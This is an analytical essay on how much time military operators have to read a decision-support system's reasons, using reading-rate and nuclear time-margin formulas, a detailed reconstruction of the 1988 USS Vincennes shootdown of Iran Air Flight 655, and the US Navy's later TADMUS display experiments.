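# Decision speed and the time military operators have to read a machine's reasons

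## How long a decision lasts, and how much can be read in it

Armed forces use software to classify aircraft on radar, recommend targets and respond to intrusions into computer networks. Much of this software consists of decision support systems, which gather data and propose an assessment or an action but leave the decision to a person. Some of it also gives reasons, which can let the person catch a mistake before anything irreversible happens, but only if there is time to read them. That time varies a great deal. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had a few minutes before they shot down an Iranian airliner they mistook for a fighter. Officers who reviewed targets in Gaza from 2023 reportedly took about twenty seconds on some of them. Software that defends a network can work at machine speed, completing an action before a person could read a description of it.

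### What a machine can give as its reasons

A machine's rationale, or explanation, is the set of reasons it gives for a classification or recommendation, in words, figures or a display. The shortest kind is a confidence score. For example, a radar system might label a track (an object the radar follows, with its number, position, course and assigned identity) as hostile with 87 per cent confidence. An operator can read that in about a second, but it gives them nothing to check. To judge the score, they need to know how often scores of 87 have turned out right, and they cannot find that out during an engagement unless someone kept count beforehand.

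Rule-based software can show that a particular rule fired because an aircraft is descending towards the ship and has not answered a radio query. The operator can read this in a few seconds and check both facts elsewhere. Image-recognition software can highlight the part of a picture that most influenced its output. The operator can see the highlight quickly, but it is harder to interpret, since a bright patch over a lorry does not show why the lorry matters.

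Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write a paragraph or several pages. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes highlights, natural-language explanations and chains of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on fact-checking software, compares explanations that justify a verdict with explanations of why the system is uncertain. Participants in fact-checking research have found the two about equally useful, but an explanation of uncertainty seems better suited to a hurried reader because it shows what needs checking.

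Reading a rationale, checking it and acting on it are separate tasks that each take time. For example, reading the sentence "the aircraft is descending" takes about a second. Checking it requires two altitude readings, taken some seconds apart, from a source other than the software that generated the sentence, and a faster reader cannot shorten that wait. Acting on it may mean pressing a key or getting an order through to another ship.

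More supporting material can slow down checking. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for verifying language-model answers in food science, notes that citations can leave users with many sources to review, and that providing evidence does not ensure that anyone scrutinises it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging a justification more strictly, by whether it helps a reader tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. By that standard, a long, fluent paragraph can be worse than one line naming a fact the operator can look up.

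### The time budget

The decision window runs from the moment a person learns that they must decide to the last moment at which the decision can still take effect. Reading has to fit into what other work leaves of it:

time left to read = decision window − time for other duties − time to act

Checking comes out of the same remainder, so every second spent on it is a second less for reading.

The nuclear industry already keeps accounts of this kind. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells analysts how to estimate whether a control-room crew can respond to an emergency in time. The analyst starts with the whole period in which a response would work and subtracts the delay before the instruments show the crew that something is wrong. The result is the time available. It has to cover the time the crew needs to notice, understand and decide, and then the time to carry out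 the action. The NRC expresses the comparison as a margin:

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required × 100%

A margin of 100 per cent means that the crew has twice as long as it needs. If the margin based on average crew times is smaller than that, the analyst must either assume that the crew will fail or justify in detail why a smaller margin is enough. The guidance also warns that people underestimate how long complex situations take, and that an interruption can lengthen a task by 30 to 100 per cent, not counting the interruption itself.

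Estimating how much an operator can read in a given time requires a reading rate. Researchers long used 300 words a minute. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average is about four words a second.

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 100 seconds. If the ship has to fire at least ten seconds before that, and the alert reaches the responsible officer at once, the decision window is 90 seconds. Other duties, such as listening to reports and answering the captain, take 30 of them. Firing takes one key press, which is assumed to take no time. That leaves 60 seconds, enough to read about 240 words if the officer checks nothing.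 A rationale of 400 words needs 100 seconds, so the missile would arrive before the officer had finished it. Even someone who reads 300 words a minute would need 80 seconds. If the officer wants half of the remaining minute for checking, the rationale can be no longer than 120 words.

The table gives the same conversion for other amounts of free time. Its middle column uses the average rate, and its column for difficult text uses 182 words a minute. Brysbaert cites that rate from a 1978 experiment in which people read easy passages at 262 words a minute.

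| Time free for reading | Difficult text | Average | Fast reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 words | 40 words | 50 words |
| 20 seconds | 61 words | 80 words | 100 words |
| 60 seconds | 182 words | 240 words | 300 words |
| 5 minutes | 910 words | 1,200 words | 1,500 words |

The average of 238 words a minute is probably too high for most military purposes. Long words slow readers down, and Brysbaert corrects for this in English by multiplying 238 by 4.6 and dividing by the mean number of letters per word in the text. People also read more slowly in a second language, which matters in a multinational headquarters. When one group of readers knew they would have to answer questions without looking back at the text, their rate fell to 93 words a minute. If one person reads the screen aloud to a commander, the average is 183 words a minute.

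In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, participants read short paragraphs at a median of 790 words a minute and still answered at least three out of four questions correctly. At that speed, 120 words take nine seconds. But readers can keep it up only for very brief intervals and need to recover afterwards, and the participants had nothing else to attend to. Reading this fast might get an officer through one emergency, but not through a whole shift.

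A longer rationale can even make failure more likely. A later NRC method treats running out of time as a cause of failure in its own right and combines two probabilities, one (Pc) that the crew goes wrong in its thinking or its actions, the other (Pt) that the task takes longer than the time available:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Some invented figures show the effect. Without a rationale, an officer misjudges 20 per cent of cases and runs out of time in 5 per cent, so the probability of failure is 24 per cent. A long rationale halves the misjudgements to 10 per cent but raises the overruns to 25 per cent, and the probability of failure rises to 32.5 per cent. The NRC also points out that the time pressure people feel depends on how they understand the situation and may not match the situation itself, so a crew may skip a rationale that it had time to read.

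### Reviewing a queue

Many recommendations do not arrive singly with a missile behind them. They collect in a list, and a team works through it. The limit here comes from a different calculation:

average review time = reviewers × shift length ÷ recommendations

Review time is the time a person spends on one recommendation before approving or rejecting it, and the formula gives its maximum average. Four reviewers on a 12-hour shift have a total of 172,800 seconds. With 600 recommendations, each gets 288 seconds, enough to read a 400-word rationale and spend about three minutes checking. With 3,000, each gets 58 seconds, which is too short to finish reading the rationale. The organisation would need 20 reviewers to restore the 288 seconds.

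Real figures will be lower, because the formula leaves no time for breaks, telephone calls or second opinions. If every recommendation needs two signatures, the time for each review falls from 58 seconds to 29. These figures are also averages. A reviewer may spend ten minutes on one difficult case and then only a few seconds on each of the next dozen.

### Who sets the limit

A missile's flight time is a threat-imposed deadline, meaning that physics or the enemy sets it. The 58 seconds are a chosen tempo, which the organisation sets through quotas, staffing or the wish to act faster than the enemy. No commander can slow the missile, so a navy has to detect it earlier, shorten the rationale or settle the rules for firing in advance. A commander with 3,000 recommendations and four reviewers can add reviewers or send them fewer recommendations.

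Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes applications in a similar way. Airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, whereas a doctor, investor or lawyer may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues and probe further. Military targeting includes both kinds of decision, and a single decision can combine the two. A person who is about to leave a building creates a real deadline, but if the analyst opens the file late because 200 others came first, staffing is also part of the reason there is so little time to read it.

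The people who design and buy the system make some of the choice earlier. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight hardly change once a system is in the field. For example, an operator cannot add a second altitude source to a console during an attack.

Much of the military case for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. His briefing "Patterns of Conflict", which appears in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, starts with the advantage in air combat of an aircraft that can change speed and direction faster than its opponent. Boyd extends this to conflict in general, where each side repeatedly observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. The side that completes this loop faster changes the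 situation while the other is still responding to the previous one, and the slower side becomes confused and overreacts or underreacts. According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but did not sketch the loop until the early 1990s.

Speed is also one reason for mission command, in which a commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as a way to delegate complex and time-sensitive decisions for advantage in combat, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. It saves the time subordinates would spend consulting superiors, and it can also mean that a junior officer is the one reading the machine's reasons.

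Operators read a machine's reasons between observing and acting, so on Boyd's account reading looks like delay. But Boyd was concerned with the difference in tempo between the two sides, and his briefing recommends stretching out the adversary's time as well as compressing one's own. Some targets are also not time-sensitive. If a warehouse will still be there tomorrow, another minute of reading makes little difference.

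### Approval and veto

If the operator runs out of time to read, a machine that needs approval keeps waiting, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead and acts. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, places these two forms of control next to each other on a ten-step scale from no assistance to full autonomy. They may look almost identical on a screen, with the same recommendation above the same rationale.

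Suppose the officer in the earlier example has 60 seconds to read a 400-word rationale and is still reading when the time runs out. If the ship needs the officer's approval to fire, it does not fire, which is dangerous if the track is a missile. If the officer only has a veto, the ship fires, which is dangerous if the track is an airliner.

The FAA advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. Missile defence already uses more automation than that. ARI lists several systems, some decades old, that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries. Shneiderman objects to one-dimensional scales of automation because they present more automation as necessarily less human control,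 when good design can provide plenty of both. This argument is persuasive when people have minutes to decide, but for the fastest systems Shneiderman too accepts little human control and relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

### Automation bias

Human approval is not a safeguard if the person gives it out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. When the machine is wrong, this bias leads to overreliance, in which the person accepts the wrong advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. A rationale can help only with errors of commission, because a machine that has missed an approaching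 aircraft gives the operator no reasons to read.

Automation bias can also occur when decisions are not rushed. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, although nobody there had to decide in seconds. They add that time constraints, workload and stress can either worsen or reduce the bias. Experience does not reliably prevent it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

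Short windows remove the chance to deliberate, which is one defence against false information. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people tend to believe incoming information whatever their mental workload, and that thinking longer helps them spot false headlines. An officer who spends the whole minute reading 240 words without checking them may well become more confident, whether or not the machine is right. Several studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* found that explanations raised people's agreement with a model regardless of whether its answer was correct. Other studies have found that explanations can help people use a machine's advice more appropriately, and some experiments have tested readers under time pressure.

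## 1988: the USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers, displays and missiles, measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly throughout.

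Most of what is known comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements. The investigators could compare witnesses' memories with magnetic tapes that recorded the radar data second by second and many of the operators' button presses.

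The crew had grounds to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and US warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had fired on the US frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had spotted the jet nine minutes before it fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, and lost his career for failing to defend the ship. Commanders then reminded captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack around 4 July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. When Flight 655 took off, the Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats for four minutes.

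### How long the crew had

The investigators reconstructed this sequence from the tapes, logs and testimony. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship, and altitudes are those Aegis recorded.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the airliner |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator announces a possible F-14 |
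| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Officers tell the regional commander they will fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | over 12,000 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 ft | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | First missile hits |

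Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, had a decision window of only about four minutes (three minutes and 40 seconds by Fogarty's figure), counted from when he learned of a possible threat. Crist used the term more narrowly and gave Rogers less than a minute, as the aircraft approached the ten-mile mark. Crowe's endorsement gives the shortest interval, 20 to 30 seconds between the first report that the aircraft was descending and the decision to fire.

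The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute. Rogers believed that an F-14 might carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, and that his own defences would be less likely to work inside ten. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the Navy's history director, notes that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted F-14s with such missiles, only a judgement that it could have. Rogers understood his deadline as imposed by a threat, although the threat did not exist. He had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he waited more than a minute longer because the ship had picked up no radar emissions that would confirm a fighter.

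At the average reading rate, a person can read about 950 words in four minutes and 80 to 120 in 20 to 30 seconds. Rogers had little of that time free. He was directing the gunfight and commanding two other US ships. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew read sensor data and control weapons. Rogers kept his display on the gunboats and relied on what people told him about the aircraft.

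In the last minute or so, the officer coordinating the air-warfare consoles repeatedly received the two-word prompt "select weapon", and he pressed the wrong button five times before pressing the right one. Another operator tried more than 20 times to get the system to assign a guidance radar, which required someone's authorisation first. The coordinating officer was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training, so he may have read the prompt without knowing what it required.

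### How an airliner became an F-14

The error started with standing instructions to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator applied that label as the airliner crossed the coast. Crist later ordered the instructions corrected.

The identification supervisor, who had to work out what each aircraft was, then checked a list of commercial flights. Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 but took off 27 minutes late. Cox adds that the room was dark and that a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai made the schedule harder to use. The supervisor reported that no flight was due.

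The supervisor also used IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout. But early in the flight, the supervisor's IFF unit displayed one Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

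Fogarty concluded that the airliner did not send this reply. The unit displayed replies only from a limited area, set by a "range gate". The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered the query, and atmospheric conditions that day let radio signals travel unusually far. The main Aegis computers, which match each reply to a track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

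The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuits. Several people believed the ship's signals-intelligence room had also reported an F-14. Fogarty thought it probably had, but the room's staff denied it. If the staff were right, those people had mistaken one stray reply for two independent sources. An operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the senior officers' large screens, which showed the label without the evidence for it.

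Two people came close to correcting the mistake. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the officers informed about tracks, queried the aircraft's transponder again and got only a Mode III reply. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the reply did not rule out a fighter, and he remained convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Another officer saw that it was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

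The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Some of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them. Cox points out that nobody called the airliner on the air traffic control frequencies.

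The frigate Sides, 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment, and two of its crew thought it was an airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, judged it no threat, but accounts differ on when he realized it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson had already concluded this but said nothing because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he realized it only after the missiles had hit. The Sides crew had an easier task, since their ship was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, but they show that it was possible to identify the aircraft correctly.

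### The reports of descent

Rogers received correct reports of the aircraft's altitude until it was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending by 1,000 feet a mile and gaining speed, although its recorded altitude rose the whole time. He repeated this in every gap on the voice circuit, eventually shouting, because he was afraid that the gunboats would make the senior officers forget the aircraft.

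The reports reached Rogers through his air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him and passed them on as fact. In his endorsement of the Fogarty report, General Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout on the adviser's console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. This small text display listed the course, speed, altitude, distance and IFF codes of whichever track the user had selected. A single look would have been enough, because the coordinator thought the aircraft had begun descending from about 11,000 feet, and the readout would have shown more than 12,000. Crist's point assumes that the adviser had selected the airliner or would have taken a moment to do so. The tapes do not show which track he had selected.

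The adviser explained why he had not looked: "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the men making the reports and considered them reliable. Rogers did not look either, since he thought his operators were better trained than he was to read the display. This is almost the opposite of automation bias, because the officers trusted each other over a machine that was right. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information Aegis generated.

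Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left the less experienced one to coordinate the consoles, which removed a second check on the reports. The officer beside him also had to handle radio reports to headquarters about both the air and the surface fighting, which left him less time to read.

Crowe defended the officers by saying that nobody can double-check every piece of data during a battle. That is true, but this was a report that the aircraft had suddenly changed its behaviour just as Rogers was about to decide. Crowe himself recommended that one of the two air-warfare officers should confirm such reports.

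### Scenario fulfilment and other explanations

Fogarty's team could not fully explain why people had reported a descent. They asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and adopted the term "scenario fulfilment". It means that someone already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. On this account, the Mode II report convinced the coordinator that an F-14 was attacking, so he expected it to dive. He also thought the officer in charge of the consoles was weak and began to take the lead, which gave his reports more weight.

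The crew's memories show how far their beliefs could shift. Several operators recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or before firing, but according to the tapes, the falling wreckage passed through that height about half a minute after the missiles hit. One man remembered hearing of a drop of 5,000 or 6,000 feet, though his console did not display altitude. Still, scenario fulfilment would explain almost any mistake by a confident person, and the medical team arrived only after the hearings had closed.

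Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator read out distances that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two himself. This fits rather well with the coordinator's memory of the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. Someone who mistakes miles for thousands of feet would also think an approaching aircraft was descending exactly 1,000 feet per mile.

Rogers had a third explanation. Dotterway (1992) set it out and tested it in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The Sides entered the same aircraft in the shared data network as 4131, and Aegis adopted that number without alerting anyone. Another ship then used 4474 for a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending more than 100 miles away. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed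 in the old number and read out the A-6's figures.

Dotterway compared the recorded data with the witnesses' recollections and found support for Rogers's account. The tapes show that an operator selected the number 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes's message after the shootdown gave the target's speed as 445 knots, but the airliner was flying at 383 knots when the first missile hit. Fogarty had ruled out that two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Rogers described a different error. Cox accepts Rogers's version. That version explains the early reports of a descent better than the later ones. The later reports came more than a minute after the aircraft had passed 20 miles, from a coordinator whose console should have shown the airliner climbing.

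Whether a machine's reasons could have helped depends on what caused the error. A short line giving the aircraft's distance and whether it was climbing might have exposed a misread figure or a wrong track number within seconds. If the track number was wrong, an accurate description of the A-6 that left out its distance would have made the mistake worse. If the coordinator was distorting whatever he read, more text on his screen might not have helped, and someone less convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 would have had to read it.

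### Whether the altitude decided the matter

Crist thought the last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, may have been pivotal. Crowe found the altitude error the most puzzling mistake but doubted that it had been decisive. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and that Rogers could not discount the other warning signs: the aircraft had come from a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship, and did not answer. Even without the F-14 label, it would have remained "assumed hostile". Crowe also told reporters that Rogers already had permission to fire when the reports of descent began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

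But Rogers had held that permission since about 06:51 and had let the 20-mile mark pass without using it. He turned the key within 30 seconds of the first reports of descent. The timing supports Crist's view but doesn't prove it, because the aircraft was also nearing the ten-mile limit and Rogers would soon have had to decide anyway. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many.

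### Why the ship was there

Crowe and Crist both supported the decision to fire, given what Rogers had been told. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary action. Other officers were more critical. Carlson later wrote that the Vincennes was known for its aggressiveness and had been nicknamed "Robo Cruiser", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*.

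In Cox's account, Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station towards the gunboats that morning. A superior countermanded the move, but Rogers turned back towards the boats at full speed when his helicopter reported that it was under fire. Cox thinks the boats had probably fired a warning burst. The Vincennes followed them into Iranian waters. The regional commander did not know this when he gave permission to fire on them. The original Fogarty report records the entry in one line, which is blank in the 1988 public version. Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong.

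Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that some in Washington suspected officials of leaking the human-error explanation to protect Aegis from criticism. The tapes contain no evidence that the radar failed, but they don't show whether a system built for the open ocean suited a crowded gulf, or whether its designers had made the right information easy enough to find. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding later examined the Navy's part in this in a study of software acquisition and military accidents.

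These criticisms matter because Rogers's earlier choices helped determine how much time he could use before the deadline set by the approaching aircraft. The gunfight took most of his attention during the four minutes, and Fogarty acknowledged that it left Rogers very little time to verify what his crew told him. It had also brought the ship to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so an airliner on its normal route appeared to be flying straight at the ship.

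### The displays

People, not Aegis, identified the aircraft as an F-14, and the system gave no reasons for treating it as one. Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft. The case is therefore evidence about how people read figures under pressure, but it cannot show how the crew would have responded to a machine's rationale. Officers who did not look at an accurate number might not have looked at an accurate sentence either. An invented line such as "climbing through 12,000 feet, civil code only, inside airway" takes a little over two seconds to read if it appears where people are already looking.

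The senior officers were looking at four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track as a symbol on a map, with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could add a label of up to 24 characters. The mistaken label was on these screens, but they could not show altitude in real time, so the figure that contradicted the label appeared only on the small readouts. Because those readouts gave altitude as a number, a user had to compare two values to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

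Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider an option to show altitude on the large screens and investigate why the overloaded voice circuit had degraded. He also wanted the range gate to be able to follow the selected aircraft automatically, but the public version omits this recommendation. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. He thought a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and that the crucial information should be on the large screens so that officers did not have to keep shifting their attention between displays. Fogarty and Crist also called for research into how stress affects crews, and the programme that followed later tested displays that gave reasons.

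## After 1988: the US Navy's displays that gave reasons

Three months before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, a Navy laboratory in San Diego published *Alerting, Explanation, and Knowledge Acquisition for a Naval Threat Assessment Expert System* (Gadbois, 1988). The report described a program that explained its own warnings to the officer who watches for threats on a naval command ship. The program was an expert system, which reaches conclusions by applying rules that human specialists have supplied.

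The officer first told the program what to look for, such as two ships that could both reach the carrier and would pass within 200 nautical miles of it. When the incoming data met every condition, the program issued a warning. If the officer asked why, it listed each condition, the data that satisfied it and a level of confidence. The program wrote this text in advance, so nobody had to wait for it. But the sample explanation for two ships is roughly 280 words long, which takes more than a minute to read at the average rate. Some of it is repetition, and it includes conditions the program added for its own calculations, which could confuse the officer who had set the others.

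The program could also trace the rules behind each piece of data. Its programmers used these traces to find faults, but most users never asked for them. The program also checked only that all the conditions were in its memory, not that they had been true at the same time, and more explanation would not have fixed this. Two hostile ships that visited an area on different days could therefore trigger a warning about a joint force. Every line of the explanation would be accurate, so the officer would have to compare the dates to see that the warning was wrong.

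### How experts recognise a threat

After the shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). According to *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991), the San Diego laboratory ran it jointly with a Navy training centre in Orlando. San Diego worked on displays and Orlando on training.

The designers of many earlier decision aids assumed that a good decision means weighing every option. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, list the steps: specify the task's features, identify all the options, choose the criteria, weight each criterion, rate every option on every criterion, add up the results and pick the best. An officer with four options and six criteria has 24 ratings to make. At five seconds each, these take two minutes, half the time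 Captain Rogers had on the *Vincennes*. The situation may also change before the officer finishes.

Psychologists who studied firefighters, pilots and officers at work found that experts rarely decide this way. They more often compare the situation with ones they remember, which is called feature matching. Once they recognise the situation, they usually know a response that has worked before, and they use the remaining time to check whether it is feasible. The psychologist Gary Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. When the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, experts turn to story generation, also called explanation-based reasoning. They explain the evidence with an account of what the aircraft is doing, and make assumptions to cover whatever does not fit.

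The main paper on the Navy's new display, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), cites a 1993 analysis of how officers in a combat information centre assess a situation. Feature matching accounted for 87 per cent of information exchanges and story generation for 12 per cent. Officers almost always chose what to do by recognising a tactic that fitted their rules of engagement.

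These figures describe how officers think but don't measure how often they are right. On the Vincennes, several things about the airliner matched an attack, and altitude alone could not show whether it was a threat. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers generally regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and those below 10,000 as more of a threat, but find those in between hard to classify. Flight 655 was at just over 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the firing key. A display that only sped up matching might have helped the crew reach the same wrong answer sooner, so the designers also wanted to show evidence that did not match.

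### Mistakes without the new display

The researchers first studied teams using ordinary displays. *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (Hutchins and Duffy, 1992) describes the simulator, a network of six personal computers that reproduced the main posts in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) reports on ten pilot sessions, each with a team playing three scenarios. The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf, where aircraft of uncertain origin approached and did not answer warnings. Most ended with the aircraft flying away, as such encounters often do at sea.

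Expert observers noted 148 errors, or about five per run. Teams lost track of the overall situation 33 times, failed to act on information from a colleague 21 times and were slow to notice or respond to an important track 15 times. They issued warnings late ten times and too early twice. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one. Morrison and colleagues add that officers in these early tests misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

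Both mistakes resemble explanations for the reports of descent on the Vincennes, and they happened in a laboratory where nobody was in danger. They make a simple slip in 1988 more plausible, though they do not show which explanation was right. The total of 148 errors is less informative, because teams improved from one scenario to the next, which suggests that some of the errors probably came from unfamiliarity with the simulator.

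### What the display showed

The designers chose not to automate the decision. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) distinguishes command displays, which tell the user what to do without saying why, from status displays, which show what is known about the situation. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons before trusting the instruction. The prototype therefore consisted mainly of status displays, in six modules on one screen.

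| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled figures for one track, and whether the system considered it a threat |
| Track history | A graph of the track's movements, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Planned actions, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
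| Comparison to normal values | Whether each measurement fitted a typical threat or non-threat |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks and the latest alert about each |

The top three modules were for decisions that had to be made within seconds or a minute or two. The track history showed a climbing aircraft as a rising line, so an officer did not have to remember and compare successive altitudes. The second version of the prototype added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after the shootdown. The response manager in effect drew the decision window for each action as a bar, with a pointer that moved as the aircraft came closer.

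The basis for assessment module gave the fullest rationale. The officer chose a reading of the track (threat, non-threat or unknown), and the module listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it. For Flight 655, the evidence for a threat might have been that the aircraft came from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered. The evidence against would have been that it was climbing, sending a civil code and flying inside an airway. To accept the threat reading, the officer would have had to assume that the aircraft carried a weapon able to reach the ship. In note form, this rationale is fewer than 30 words long and takes about seven seconds to read.

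Seeing the assumption written down could also prompt an officer to test it, for example by sending a friendly aircraft to look. But the table's quality depended on its data, which the simulator supplied directly in the laboratory. On the Vincennes, a table that drew on the main Aegis computers would have left out the stray military reply, because those computers never recorded it. If the identification supervisor had entered the reply by hand, the table would have shown it as more evidence for an attack.

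### The experiment with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version with eight teams of experienced officers. They focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting on the commanding officer's behalf. Each team played four scenarios, two with ordinary displays and two with the prototype added, and the order varied between teams. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many tracks, some highly ambiguous, and little time to deal with each.

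At set points, the experimenters asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. Officers using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference near the end, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams using the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against an imminent threat.

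They also talked less, mainly because they had less need to ask each other for sensor data such as an aircraft's speed, altitude or identity. This is encouraging because Rogers had received the false reports of descent by voice while a screen showed the correct altitude.

But the experiment did not measure the mistake that had prompted it. A team scored well by defending itself against real threats, and the published results do not say how often anyone fired at a neutral aircraft. With so few runs, even a perfect record would have meant little. The eight teams completed 16 runs with the prototype. If the true chance of a mistaken attack were 17 per cent per run, and the runs were independent, 16 runs would still pass without one about one time in twenty:

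(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

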